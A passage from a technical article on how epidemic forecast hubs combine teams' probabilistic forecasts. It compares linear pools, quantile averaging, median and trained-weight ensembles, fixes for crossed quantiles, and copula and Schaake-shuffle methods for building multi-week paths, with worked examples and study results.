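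This is strong evidence about expert panels, but most of the experts were poorly calibrated. Only 140 of the 530 would have passed the test at the 5% level. The quantile averages were also about twice as informative as the pools. When Cooke multiplied the informativeness score by the calibration score, the methods almost tied on average, at 0.14 for quantile averaging and 0.15 for the pool. A few studies in which quantile averaging did very well raised its average, so it was the less reliable choice.

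For hubs, the closest evidence comes from Shandross and colleagues, who rebuilt FluSight's ensembles for the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons from 42 models' forecasts. They gave all the models equal weight and averaged the scores over every place except the whole country:

| | WIS | Outcomes inside 50% intervals | Outcomes inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, normal tails | 34.39 | 57% | 96% |
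| Linear pool, lognormal tails | 34.39 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 37.67 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 39.48 | 46% | 78% |
| Baseline | 47.10 | 50% | 78% |

Quantile averaging had a WIS about 15% higher than the pool's, probably because the teams were too confident. Among the ten individual models with submissions regular enough for comparison, 95% intervals contained between 45% and 92% of outcomes. The pool's extra width made up for this but also made its 50% intervals somewhat too wide.

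One unusual winter heavily influenced the result. Influenza peaked early and high in 2022–23, after COVID-19 measures had disrupted its spread for years, and the pool's lead was largest then. The methods based on quantiles did better in calmer periods. Since the WIS grows with the number of admissions, an average over two seasons gives most weight to the weeks when wide intervals were useful. A hospital may want that weighting, but we can't tell from two seasons how often such a winter will come.

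Other epidemic forecasts fit the same pattern. Shandross and her co-authors report that simple pools of short-term forecasts tend to be too wide, but that a trimmed pool worked best for long-range COVID-19 projections, where models were more overconfident. A hub can check its own archive for overconfidence. If most teams' 95% intervals contain far fewer than 95% of outcomes, the pool is worth trying. Quantile averaging is the better starting point if the teams are well calibrated, unless they disagree about something like a new variant.

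### The same choice for neural networks

Machine learning researchers face this choice when they train a neural network several times from different random settings and combine the slightly different forecast distributions that result. *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026) compared both methods on 12 data sets, with seven ways of generating the training runs and three types of network. The three types output a normal distribution, a flexible quantile function and a histogram, respectively.

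Both methods improved on the average single run. Quantile averaging was better when the runs were calibrated or too cautious, and pooling was better when they were overconfident. On a data set of only 506 cases, two of the three network types were strongly overconfident. Pooling calibrated their forecasts, whereas quantile averaging reduced the overconfidence only a little. Across all the tests, the two methods performed almost equally for the first two types of network, while quantile averaging was better in about three-quarters of the comparisons for histograms.

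Schulz and his co-authors also tried a more flexible quantile average,

q(τ) = a + w Σ qᵢ(τ),

where a shifts the whole forecast and w no longer has to be one divided by the number of runs. A larger w stretches the forecast and a smaller one narrows it. They chose both numbers to minimise the CRPS on data they had held back from training. This version often did best, especially on large data sets, because it can correct a consistent bias or a wrong spread. With few held-back cases, the gain varied more.

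These results support quantile averaging for repeated runs of one model on the same data, where most of the disagreement is noise. But teams in a hub use different models and data, and Schulz and colleagues suggest that the pool may represent the possible scenarios better when the models differ.

### Methods in between

A hub that finds the pool too wide can trim it. At each value, exterior trimming drops the highest and lowest of the teams' cumulative probabilities and averages the rest. When Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate to their simulation, the trimmed pool beat the ordinary one for the peak count in 69% of outcomes. Interior trimming drops the central probabilities instead, which widens the pool and suits teams that are overconfident and too similar. Trimming everything but the middle leaves the median, and it then mostly doesn't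 matter whether the hub combines probabilities or quantiles. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora, Fransen and colleagues, 2013) shows that the two methods give the same result under certain conditions.

Another approach is to pool first and then adjust the result. The beta-transformed pool passes each pooled probability through the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible curve from 0 to 1. With both parameters set to 2, a pooled probability p becomes 3p² − 2p³. The value at the pool's 10% level moves to the 2.8% level, so the forecast becomes narrower. Fitting the parameters requires past outcomes, which a new hub doesn't have.

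The geometric pool multiplies the densities of the n teams, takes the nth root and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. For teams A and B, this gives a normal distribution with mean 116 and standard deviation 6.3. This distribution is even narrower than the quantile average and much closer to B, the more confident team, so the geometric pool would be a poor remedy for overconfidence.

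In 2025, Taylor and Meng proposed a more literal compromise, angular averaging, which averages CDFs along sloping lines instead of horizontal or vertical ones. Each line falls from left to right, so it crosses every rising CDF once, and the combined CDF passes through the average of the crossing points. Suppose the lines fall by 0.02 in probability per admission. One of them crosses team A's CDF at 110 admissions and a probability of 0.841, and team B's at 121.4 admissions and 0.613. The combined CDF then passes through the midpoint, at 115.7 admissions and a probability of 0.727. At that probability, the quantile average is 114.5 and the pool's quantile is 119.7. Steeper lines would bring the result closer to the pool.

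In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng let the slope of the averaging lines change along the curve. They had found that one direction could work better in the tails and the other in the centre of COVID-19 death forecasts, and that the change between them was gradual. Their radial averaging draws the lines from one or more fixed points, like spokes. With suitable points, the lines are horizontal in both tails and vertical in the middle, or the other way round. The combined forecast can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the pool. The results on COVID-19 deaths supported the method, but choosing the points requires past forecasts.

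Both methods are also hard to use in a hub that covers places of very different sizes. A slope of 0.02 per admission is moderate for teams A and B, but for a country with 100 times as many admissions, the same lines would be almost vertical compared with the CDFs, and the method would turn into a linear pool. A hub would have to rescale the forecasts or set the slope separately for each place.

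## Choosing medians, weights and repairs for crossed quantiles

The US COVID-19 hub averaged the teams' quantiles for its first few months, then switched to their median in July 2020. At each level, the median ensemble takes the middle value instead of the mean, so one faulty file does much less damage. Suppose five teams give these 0.975 quantiles for a state's weekly admissions, and team 4 then adds two zeros by mistake:

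| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct files | 120 | 135 | 145 | 160 | 180 | 148 | 145 |
| One faulty file | 120 | 135 | 145 | 16,000 | 180 | 3,316 | 145 |

Even two faulty files out of five would leave the median within the range of the correct values.

Such errors were common enough to matter. Ray and colleagues blame software faults, wrong assumptions and models that overreacted to odd data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio's figures included a large spike of deaths from earlier weeks, and the teams' forecasts for the state differed by several orders of magnitude. Removing extreme forecasts instead would have risked discarding accurate ones, because when a new wave of cases began, usually no more than two teams predicted the growth accurately, and their forecasts looked like outliers too. The median has a similar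 drawback, because it hardly moves if only one team in twenty predicts a wave.

### Testing weights based on past scores

A trained ensemble uses past scores to select or weight models. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S* (2020) says that earlier work on influenza and other diseases gave some evidence that this helps. The institute's *Challenges in training ensembles to forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2021) reports that the hub's first analysis, of forecasts from late April to mid-September 2020, found no substantial and consistent gain over the equally weighted median.

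Ray and colleagues then ran a much longer test alongside the hub's weekly work, on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They compared means with medians, and equal weights with trained ones. Their main trained methods kept the ten models with the best relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and gave model m the weight

w(m) = exp(−θ r(m)) / Σ exp(−θ r(j)),

where r is a model's relative WIS and the sum runs over the selected models. If θ is zero, all the weights are equal, and a larger θ favors the better models. With θ = 5, three models with relative WIS of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 would get weights of 69%, 25% and 6%. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have given the ensemble its lowest WIS over the training weeks. For a weighted median, they took the smallest value at which the models at or below it held at least half the weight.

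They trained the weights only on the data available each week. States often revised their counts, so a model that looks good against the first figure may look bad against the corrected one. An ensemble trained on corrected data would have an advantage no hub could have in practice.

From late July 2020 to April 2021 they tried many variations. On May 3, 2021 they fixed four methods, which they then followed until March 14, 2022 in the US and in 32 European countries. The later results are stronger evidence, because the researchers had used the first period to choose the methods. Compared with the equally weighted median, the trained ensembles had these average scores:

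| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| US, development period | Better | Better |
| US, prospective period | Worse | Better |
| Europe, prospective period | Worse | Worse |

With equal weights, the median generally beat the mean in both the US and Europe. The two scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly. In Europe its average WIS for deaths was about 666 higher than the median's. But the median ensembles' quantiles tended to be lower, which worsened calibration for US cases, where the forecasts were already too low.

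### Why trained weights worked for deaths but not for cases

In the US, a few models forecast deaths consistently well, and the trained ensemble gave them more weight. It beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week, and the hub adopted it for deaths in November 2021. Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases are an early signal of deaths. Forecasters had no comparable signal for cases, and the models with the best recent scores were often extending the latest trend.

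The weights for cases therefore tended to change too late. In July 2021 the model Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best relative WIS by a wide margin. The trained ensemble gave it more weight, but the model kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened with another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, in the Omicron wave the following January. Over the whole prospective period, the trained median's average WIS for cases was about 2,387 higher than the equally weighted median's.

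Under the definition above, a model with more than half the weight alone determines every quantile of a weighted median. In January 2022 the researchers tested limits on the weight of any one model. For cases, limits of 0.2 to 0.3 improved the average WIS considerably, mostly around the peaks of waves. For deaths, a limit of 0.3 or higher made little difference. The hub adopted a limit of 0.3 that month, although the tests were retrospective.

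Limits cannot make past performance a better predictor of future performance. When Ray and colleagues calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight, they found only a weak correlation between one week's weights and the next. A further problem in Europe was that about half the models covered only a few countries. Many countries therefore had forecasts from only a few of the ten models selected as best for the ensemble.

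Even when the teams' relative skill is stable, weights can do harm because a hub has to estimate them. Suppose two teams make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the first team gets weight w, the variance of the combined error is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)².

The best weight is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.6, but equal weights are almost as good at 0.625. If a hub estimates the weight from the teams' squared errors in 12 independent weeks, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.13, and the expected variance will be about 0.64, which is worse than with equal weights.

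### Evidence from Germany and Poland

Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2022), in *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared three ensembles over 12 weeks in early 2021. They had named the median as their main method in advance, because they expected it to cope better with occasional misguided forecasts. Their weighted mean used weights inversely proportional to each model's average WIS over its last six forecasts with known outcomes. The national forecasts had these average WIS values:

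| | Median | Mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cases, 1 week ahead | 4,660 | 5,277 | 5,294 |
| German cases, 2 weeks ahead | 12,734 | 13,662 | 13,824 |
| German deaths, 1 week ahead | 150 | 152 | 149 |
| German deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 225 | 219 | 207 |
| Polish cases, 1 week ahead | 4,403 | 4,784 | 4,689 |
| Polish cases, 2 weeks ahead | 16,241 | 15,573 | 15,580 |
| Polish deaths, 1 week ahead | 103 | 114 | 111 |
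| Polish deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 137 | 152 | 144 |

The median was best in five of the eight rows. Weighting improved the mean in all four rows for deaths but only one for cases. This resembles the US pattern, but 12 weeks are too few to be conclusive. The weights also fluctuated a lot. The mean never failed badly here, perhaps partly because the organisers removed some highly implausible forecasts by hand.

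In *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues (2025) tested weights on nowcasts, which estimate what recent counts will be once late reports have come in. They combined eight models' nowcasts of COVID-19 hospitalizations in Germany and scored the results over 81 days in early 2022. Weights inversely proportional to past scores gained very little over equal weights. A version that also tuned how strongly the weights depended on past scores did slightly worse than equal weights for the whole country, and very slightly better for the 16 states, which provided 16 times as much training data. That fits the explanation that errors in estimating the weights cancel out their benefits.

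Amaral and colleagues also corrected each model for its past biases and for intervals that were too narrow or too wide. Almost every model improved, yet an ensemble of the corrected models scored worse than an ensemble of the original models. They suggest that the correction may have made the models too similar. All these tests were retrospective, so they did not include some problems a working hub would face, such as missing or faulty files.

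For a new hub, the equally weighted median is the sensible default. Trained weights are worth trying once several teams have a stable record on the same target, as they did for US deaths. Limiting each weight seems an easy precaution.

### What a median does to the shape

The median ensemble's quantiles are always in order if every team's are. Each team's 0.75 quantile is at least as high as its 0.5 quantile, so the middle of the 0.75 quantiles can't be lower than the middle of the 0.5 quantiles. But neighboring quantiles may come from different teams. Suppose a third team, C, joins teams A and B from the comparison with the linear pool, and all three forecasts are normal distributions:

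| Quantile level | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A (mean 100, standard deviation 10) | 80.4 | 93.3 | 100 | 106.7 | 119.6 |
| Team B (mean 120, standard deviation 5) | 110.2 | 116.6 | 120 | 123.4 | 129.8 |
| Team C (mean 110, standard deviation 30) | 51.2 | 89.8 | 110 | 130.2 | 168.8 |
| Median ensemble | 80.4 | 93.3 | 110 | 123.4 | 129.8 |

The ensemble takes its lower quantiles from A, its median from C and its upper quantiles from B. When every quantile level is included, it switches from A to C at 95 admissions, where its density falls by two-thirds, and from C to B at 122, where its density rises sixfold. Each team's density has one hump, but the ensemble's has two, with abrupt edges that aren't in any team's model. This hardly matters to someone who only reads off the 95% interval, but it matters more to someone who rebuilds a density from the listed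 quantiles.

### How weights can make quantiles cross

A hub might want different weights at different levels, for instance because one team is good at forecasting the centre of the distribution and another at forecasting the tails. But the combined quantiles may then be out of order. Suppose a hub averages only teams A and B, and gives B a weight of 0.8 at level 0.75 and 0.2 at level 0.9:

| Quantile level | Team A | Team B | Weight on B | Combined |
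|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 106.7 | 123.4 | 0.8 | 120.0 |
| 0.9 | 112.8 | 126.4 | 0.2 | 115.5 |

According to this list, admissions have a 75% chance of being at most 120.0 but a 90% chance of being at most 115.5. No distribution fits both statements, since every outcome that is at most 115.5 is also at most 120.0. Using the same weights at every level can't cause this problem, because each team's contribution then rises or stays the same from one quantile to the next.

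The evidence for such flexibility varies by setting. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* combined six models on 34 standard machine-learning data sets, with 99 quantile levels. More flexible weights generally gave better scores, especially where the outcomes were more predictable. But the tests split each data set at random, so a model's performance on the training cases was a good guide to its performance on the rest. An epidemic hub can't assume that past performance will be as good a guide to future performance. With ten models and 23 levels, it would also have to estimate 230 weights, often from a few months of data. When Ray and colleagues let the weights vary by level, the average WIS got worse, and the forecasts became narrower and less well calibrated in the tails.

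### Sorting and isotonic regression

The simplest repair is to sort the values, so that 115.5 becomes the 0.75 quantile and 120.0 the 0.9 quantile. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) calls this "rearrangement" and interprets the sorted curve as the quantiles of the number one gets by picking a level at random and reading off the value there.

Isotonic regression instead finds the ordered list closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared changes. In the example, it replaces both values with their average, about 117.8 admissions. This puts a 15% probability on that single value, which is awkward if someone later needs a density.

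Adding up the pinball losses at the two levels gives these totals:

| Outcome | Crossed | Sorted | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 2.71 |
| 118 | 2.75 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| 130 | 20.55 | 19.88 | 20.21 |

Both repairs help in every row, and *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* proves that neither can increase the total for any outcome. To see why, write the pinball loss as

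L(τ, q, y) = τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

Suppose a lower level τ has the value u and a higher level τ′ has a smaller value v. Swapping the values doesn't change the sum of the max terms, because those terms don't depend on the level. The other terms fall by (τ′ − τ)(u − v), here 0.15 × 4.5 = 0.675. Repeatedly swapping crossed neighbors puts any list in order, so sorting a crossed list always reduces the total. Averaging the two values reduces the other terms by half as much and can't increase the sum of the max terms, because max(q − y, 0) is a convex function of q.

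The guarantee holds for the sum over all levels with equal weights, which includes the WIS for levels symmetric around 0.5. The loss at a single level can rise. If the outcome is 130, sorting increases the loss at level 0.75 from 7.5 to 10.9, while the loss at level 0.9 falls by more. If a hub counted the 0.75 level twice, sorting would increase the total for these two levels from 28.05 to 30.75. A hub that weights its levels unequally, for example to bring the WIS closer to the CRPS, therefore can't rely on the guarantee.

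The guarantee also applies only if the hub makes the repair after choosing its weights, because including the repair in the fitting may change the weights. It doesn't cover every way of putting the values in order, either. The min-max sweep starts at the median and moves outwards, raising any upper quantile that is lower than the one before it. It would set both values in the example to 120.0, and with an outcome of 110 the total would rise from 3.05 to 3.50.

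In the tests on 34 data sets, sorting never worsened the WIS, whereas the sweep did in a few cases. But repairing crossed quantiles improved the score much less than choosing better weights did. Frequent crossing is a reason for a hub to reconsider its weights, since sorting only makes the list a valid forecast.

### What tuning on the WIS leaves untested

The WIS penalizes overconfidence less than the log score does, so weights tuned on the WIS can favor an overconfident team over a cautious one that the log score would rank higher.

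This may explain a result in the nowcast study. Weighting and correcting the models generally brought the ensemble's interval coverage closer to the intended level, but the WIS hardly improved or got worse. Amaral and colleagues suggest that the WIS may not have been sensitive enough to overconfidence to reflect the change. They wanted to check the log score too, but the teams had submitted only quantiles. A hub can at least compare the coverage of each quantile before and after it introduces weights.

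The tuning also depends on which forecasts dominate the total score. Ray and colleagues chose θ using the WIS summed over all states and weeks ahead, so large states and forecasts further ahead had the most influence. When they tried separate weights for each number of weeks ahead, forecasts one and two weeks ahead improved slightly, but those three and four weeks ahead got slightly worse. One likely reason is a lack of data, since in a four-week training window only one week's forecasts are old enough for their four-week-ahead outcomes to be known.

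The weights don't depend on anything the quantiles leave out, such as a team's view of extreme weeks or of whether one bad week is likely to follow another.

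## Questions about several weeks or places at once

A hospital hiring temporary nurses for two weeks needs to know how many patients could arrive over both weeks combined. A hub's quantile lists describe each week separately, and statisticians call these forecasts marginal distributions. The two-week total also depends on how the weeks vary together, which is described by the joint distribution and isn't reported when a team submits only quantiles.

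### Adding up weekly quantiles

Suppose a team's forecast for each week is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. If the two weeks are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the total is normal with mean 200 and variance

100 + 100 + 2ρ × 100 = 200(1 + ρ).

| How the weeks are related | Standard deviation of the total | 97.5th percentile of the total |
|---|---|---|
| They offset exactly (ρ = −1) | 0 | 200 |
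| They are independent (ρ = 0) | 14.1 | 227.7 |
| They are strongly linked (ρ = 0.8) | 19.0 | 237.2 |
| They move together exactly (ρ = 1) | 20 | 239.2 |

All four rows fit the same weekly quantiles. Someone who adds the two 0.975 quantiles, 119.6 each, gets 239.2 and implicitly assumes the last row. The total can go higher still, with a 2.5% chance of being at least 244.8, if the two weeks always reach their own worst 2.5% together but the highest counts in one week come with the lowest of those bad counts in the other.

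Unlike means, the medians of several weeks generally don't sum to the median of their total. For two independent weeks of the running lognormal example, the medians sum to 109.2, while the median of the total is about 116. The Minimize Regret blog post *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* describes a company that has monthly cost forecasts and wants a 50% interval for the whole year. The solution is to simulate many possible years, add up the months within each one, and take quantiles of the totals.

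Adding the quantiles for two adjacent weeks may do little harm. A forecast that is too low this week will often be too low next week, and if the correlation between the weeks is 0.8, the sum is off by only two admissions. Adding quantiles across places is riskier. If 50 states each have the running example's forecast, their 0.975 quantiles sum to about 7,275 admissions, but if the states were independent, the national 0.975 quantile would be only about 3,580. Many teams also submit a national forecast, which gives quantiles for the national total but not for the total of, say, three neighboring states that share staff.

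### Peaks, timing and thresholds

*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) lists other quantities that forecasters may want to predict, including the highest incidence in a season, the week in which it occurs, and whether incidence in a particular week exceeds a threshold. Weekly quantiles are enough to put limits on the last of these, but the other two depend on the whole season. Suppose the running example's forecast applies to each of the next four weeks:

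| | Weeks independent | Weeks move together exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest week | 89.9 | 54.6 |
| Chance that at least one week exceeds 100 | 38% | 11% |
| Chance that all four weeks exceed 100 | 1 in 6,100 | 11% |

Assuming independence makes a high peak look more likely, a very high total look less likely, and a long run of bad weeks look almost impossible. So no single assumption is cautious for every purpose, and a hub can't choose a safe default without knowing what its users will ask.

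Weekly quantiles constrain timing even less. Suppose two weeks have identical forecasts, and the second week's outcome falls one percentile higher than the first week's, except that when the first week's is in the top 1%, the second week's is in the bottom 1%. The second week is then higher 99% of the time. Swapping the two weeks' roles makes the first week higher 99% of the time without changing either week's quantiles.

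Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, examine which forecast formats support six common tasks. Their subject is time-series foundation models, which learn from many data sets and then forecast new series. They prove that marginal distributions can't determine the probabilities of events that depend on the path, and they conclude that simulated trajectories support all six tasks directly. Weekly quantiles do so for only one:

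| Task | What weekly quantiles provide |
|---|---|
| An interval for each week | A direct answer |
| A band that contains the whole path | A cautious band, or one based on past errors or assumed dependence |
| The probability of an event over several weeks | An answer only with assumed dependence |
| The time when a threshold is first crossed, or how long it stays crossed | An answer only with assumed dependence |
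| A total over several weeks | The approximate mean, but no intervals without assumed dependence |
| Realistic scenarios | Scenarios only with assumed dependence |

The cautious band is useful because it requires no assumption about dependence. The chance that a path leaves at least one of several intervals can't exceed the sum of its chances of leaving each one. If a team's weekly forecasts are right, its four 98% intervals therefore contain the whole path at least 92% of the time. With four 95% intervals, the guarantee is only 80%.

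In their advice on scoring, Perez-Diaz and colleagues treat totals, like weekly intervals, as needing only marginal distributions. Those are enough for the expected total, but its quantiles also depend on how the weeks vary together, as the two-week example shows. Perez-Diaz and colleagues also note that Amazon's original Chronos model produced trajectories, and that the switch to quantiles in Chronos-2 made forecasting faster and more accurate. A team that uses Chronos-2 has to add the dependence between weeks itself.

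### Why week-by-week bands hide epidemic peaks

Published forecast graphs usually join the weekly intervals into a shaded band. The top of the band can be well below the height the peak could reach, so readers who use it as a guide may underestimate the peak. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) explain why with a fictional island in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*. The island's epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive, so their simulated epidemics have the same shape but different starting dates. On any one date, most of the curves are not at their peak, so the daily percentiles can be well below the peak height. The islanders rely on these percentiles and prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, although every simulated curve peaks above 4,000.

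The authors then checked simulations they had helped to produce of daily hospitalizations in Denmark from May to October 2020. On any given day, a quarter of the curves are above that day's 75th percentile. But 67% of the curves' peaks were above the 75th percentile for the day they occurred under the worst-case assumption about social distancing, 54% under a moderate one and 38% under the best case. Some excess over a quarter is inevitable, because a peak is a curve's highest point. The daily percentiles are therefore a poor guide to the peak, even though they are correct for each day.

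Juul and colleagues suggest drawing the band from whole curves. In one version, they pick 50 of the 500 curves at random, note which curves stay within the area that those 50 cover, and repeat this 100 times. The curves that stay within the area most often count as the most central, and the graph shows the area covered by the most central half. The result depends on how the curves are ranked, and Juul and colleagues say that the choice of ranking method needs more research. They also suggest counting the curves in which a particular event happens, which is easier to interpret. They use this method to estimate that the risk of at least 400 new patients a day for 40 consecutive days is below 1%. A hub that collects only quantiles can't use either method, because both require whole curves.

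### Adding dependence with a copula

A hub that has only quantiles can still construct paths if it brings in dependence from somewhere else. The usual tool is a copula, a function C that joins marginal distributions into a joint one:

P(Y₁ ≤ y₁, …, Yₕ ≤ yₕ) = C(F₁(y₁), …, Fₕ(yₕ)).

By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution can be written as its marginal distributions joined by a copula C, which describes the dependence between them. The hub can therefore keep each team's weekly forecasts and choose C separately, but those forecasts contain no information about which C is right.

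The simplest choice is to assume the quantities are independent and multiply their probabilities. *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024) did this to combine people's forecasts of when influenza hospitalizations would peak with their forecasts of how high the peak would be. The authors thought the timing and height were probably correlated and expected a more realistic copula to do better.

A Gaussian copula uses one correlation for each pair of weeks. To simulate a path, the software draws a set of correlated standard normal numbers, converts each to a quantile level and looks up the forecast at that level. If it draws 1.0 and 0.5 for two weeks of the running example, the levels are 0.84 and 0.69, and the path has 90.0 admissions followed by 70.1. The levels will rarely be among those listed, so the hub first has to rebuild each week's distribution. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample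 Paths* (2026) points out that only the drawn numbers have to be normal, so the weekly forecasts can have any shape.

The main weakness of the Gaussian copula is that the dependence between weeks fades in the extremes. With a correlation of 0.8, if the first week exceeds its 0.9 quantile, the second week exceeds its own 0.9 quantile 56% of the time. At the 0.99 quantile the figure is 38%, and it keeps falling toward zero at higher quantiles. With a Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, it levels off at about 49%. This matters for epidemics because an exceptionally bad week seems likely to be followed by another. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), which used a normal copula to join forecasts of different economic variables, calls the approach a useful workaround but "at best a second-best solution".

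The number of correlations also grows quickly with the number of outcomes. The 265 outcomes in a full submission to CDC's COVID-19 hub form 34,980 pairs. No hub has enough weeks of data to estimate a separate correlation for each pair, so a hub would have to simplify, for example by assuming that the correlation between two outcomes depends only on how many weeks apart they are.

A team with its own model and data is in a better position. The influenza model KCDE, for example, started with a separate distribution for each future week. *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* (2017) describes how KCDE's developers joined these distributions with a copula and simulated 100,000 seasons. They then had a full forecast of the onset, peak week and peak size, taken from the simulated seasons.

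### Borrowing patterns from the past

The Schaake shuffle, which Clark and colleagues introduced for weather forecasts in 2004, avoids estimating correlations. It takes samples from each week's forecast and puts them in the same order as past observations. Suppose a hub has three samples for the first week (34, 55 and 89) and three for the second (40, 65 and 105), and picks three past seasons:

| Past season | Week 1 then | Week 2 then | New path |
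|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 (highest) | 90 (middle) | 89, then 65 |
| B | 60 (lowest) | 50 (lowest) | 34, then 40 |
| C | 80 (middle) | 110 (highest) | 55, then 105 |

The shuffle changes only which samples go together, so the forecast for each week stays the same. According to *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015), the original version took its past dates from other years, within seven days of the calendar date of the forecast. It used the same dates for every location, so it also carried over links between places. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) notes that the shuffle can produce any number of paths if the historical record is long enough. This requirement is a serious limit for a hub with only a few seasons of data.

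The shuffle assumes that outcomes will vary together as they did in the past. For epidemics, this could overstate the link between weeks. Both weeks tend to be high in a bad season and low in a mild one, but teams can usually see which kind of season it is by the time they make their forecasts. The joint forecast should therefore reflect the correlation between the remaining errors.

Weather centers often use a related method, ensemble copula coupling, which takes the order from the weather model's own runs instead of from history (Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting, 2013, *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*). It can therefore reflect current conditions, but it assumes that the model gets the links between times and places right. Because the method needs these runs, a hub would have to collect trajectories from at least one team.

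A hub can also use the pattern of past forecast errors in its own archive. For each earlier forecast, it records where the outcome fell in each week's distribution, perhaps near level 0.9 one week ahead and 0.8 two weeks ahead. It then builds new paths from these combinations of levels. *Vine Copula VAR* (2026) distinguishes between measuring the levels in the original forecasts and in distributions re-estimated later from all the data. Using the original forecasts bases the dependence on the errors forecasters actually made, but the resulting estimate can be less precise. The method assumes that errors will continue to go together as before, which could stop being true if a new variant appears or a team changes its model. It also requires an archive, which a new hub doesn't have.

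### Two tests from late 2026

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, compared several of these approaches on 94 forecasting tasks from many fields. They took quantile forecasts from two foundation models, Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3, and built 32 paths from each forecast. They then scored the paths in six ways, which covered the whole path, its changes from one period to the next, the differences between periods, the total, the maximum and the time when a threshold was first crossed. The combined result shows how far the loss fell below that of a simple seasonal forecast, so higher is better:

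| Assumed dependence | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| All periods move together exactly | 0.460 | 0.474 |
| Independent periods | 0.475 | 0.492 |
| Patterns from blocks of past data | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| D-vine, a copula built up from pairs | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Correlation between neighboring periods | 0.527 | 0.545 |

The simplest method of using history did best. For each series, it estimates one correlation between neighboring periods and assumes that the correlation weakens as periods get further apart. With TimesFM-3, this cut the loss by about 10% compared with assuming independence. Adding quantiles makes the assumption in the first row, which came last. That result combines six scores, so it doesn't show how the assumption did on totals alone.

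The paper also introduces PathFM, a model that generates whole paths. Its larger version scored 0.546, and its lead of 0.001 over the best completed quantile forecast was far from statistically significant. The way PathFM joins values into paths still helped. Keeping all its values for each period but joining them using the neighboring-period correlation lowered the score from 0.552 to 0.532, and joining them independently lowered it to 0.467. PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 was also larger, at 0.03, when both models saw only 64 past observations. That is just over a year of weekly data, so a hub facing a new disease would have good reason to prefer paths from the teams.

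In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of method matters in a practical decision. They forecast the power use of a cluster of 448 graphics processors at nine quantile levels, and turned each forecast into 200 paths in four ways. The first method sampled each period independently, and the second used a Gaussian copula. The third, the residual bootstrap, added whole past error paths to the median forecast. The fourth, which they call the Schaake shuffle, kept the forecast distributions and used only the ranks of past errors.

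They used the paths to choose how much reserve power to hold for the whole forecast period. Holding a unit of reserve cost a tenth as much as being a unit short, so the right reserve would fall short 10% of the time. For hourly forecasts one day ahead, over two months in 2021, the results were:

| | Energy score | Variogram score | Misfit of the peak | Cost | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
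| Independent | 12.23 | 250.5 | 0.66 | 1.002 | 3.3% |
| Gaussian copula | 11.78 | 163.0 | 0.16 | 0.935 | 5.2% |
| Residual bootstrap | 12.16 | 159.7 | 0.17 | 1.026 | 7.6% |
| Ranks of past errors | 11.75 | 156.6 | 0.09 | 0.896 | 7.6% |

The misfit is zero if observed peaks are spread evenly through the forecast distribution of peaks, and close to 1 if they all fall at one end. Independent sampling did badly because it treated consecutive errors as unrelated when their correlation was about 0.9. This exaggerated the peaks, as in the four-week example, and led to a reserve of 9.43 kilowatts instead of 7.59. Borrowing ranks reduced the cost by 10.6% here and by 7.4% and 9.1% on two shorter tasks. The residual bootstrap produced realistic paths but had the highest cost, because it did not account for how uncertain each new forecast was.

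This is good evidence for borrowing the ranks of past errors when a long archive exists. But it comes from one cluster with thousands of past forecasts, whereas an influenza hub gains only a few dozen a year for each place.

### Scoring whole paths

The WIS can't tell these methods apart, because the weekly forecasts are the same in each case. The most common score for whole paths is the energy score,

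ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the observed path, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two paths. With only one week, it equals the CRPS. The variogram score instead compares the differences between weeks:

VS = Σ w(i, j) (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²,

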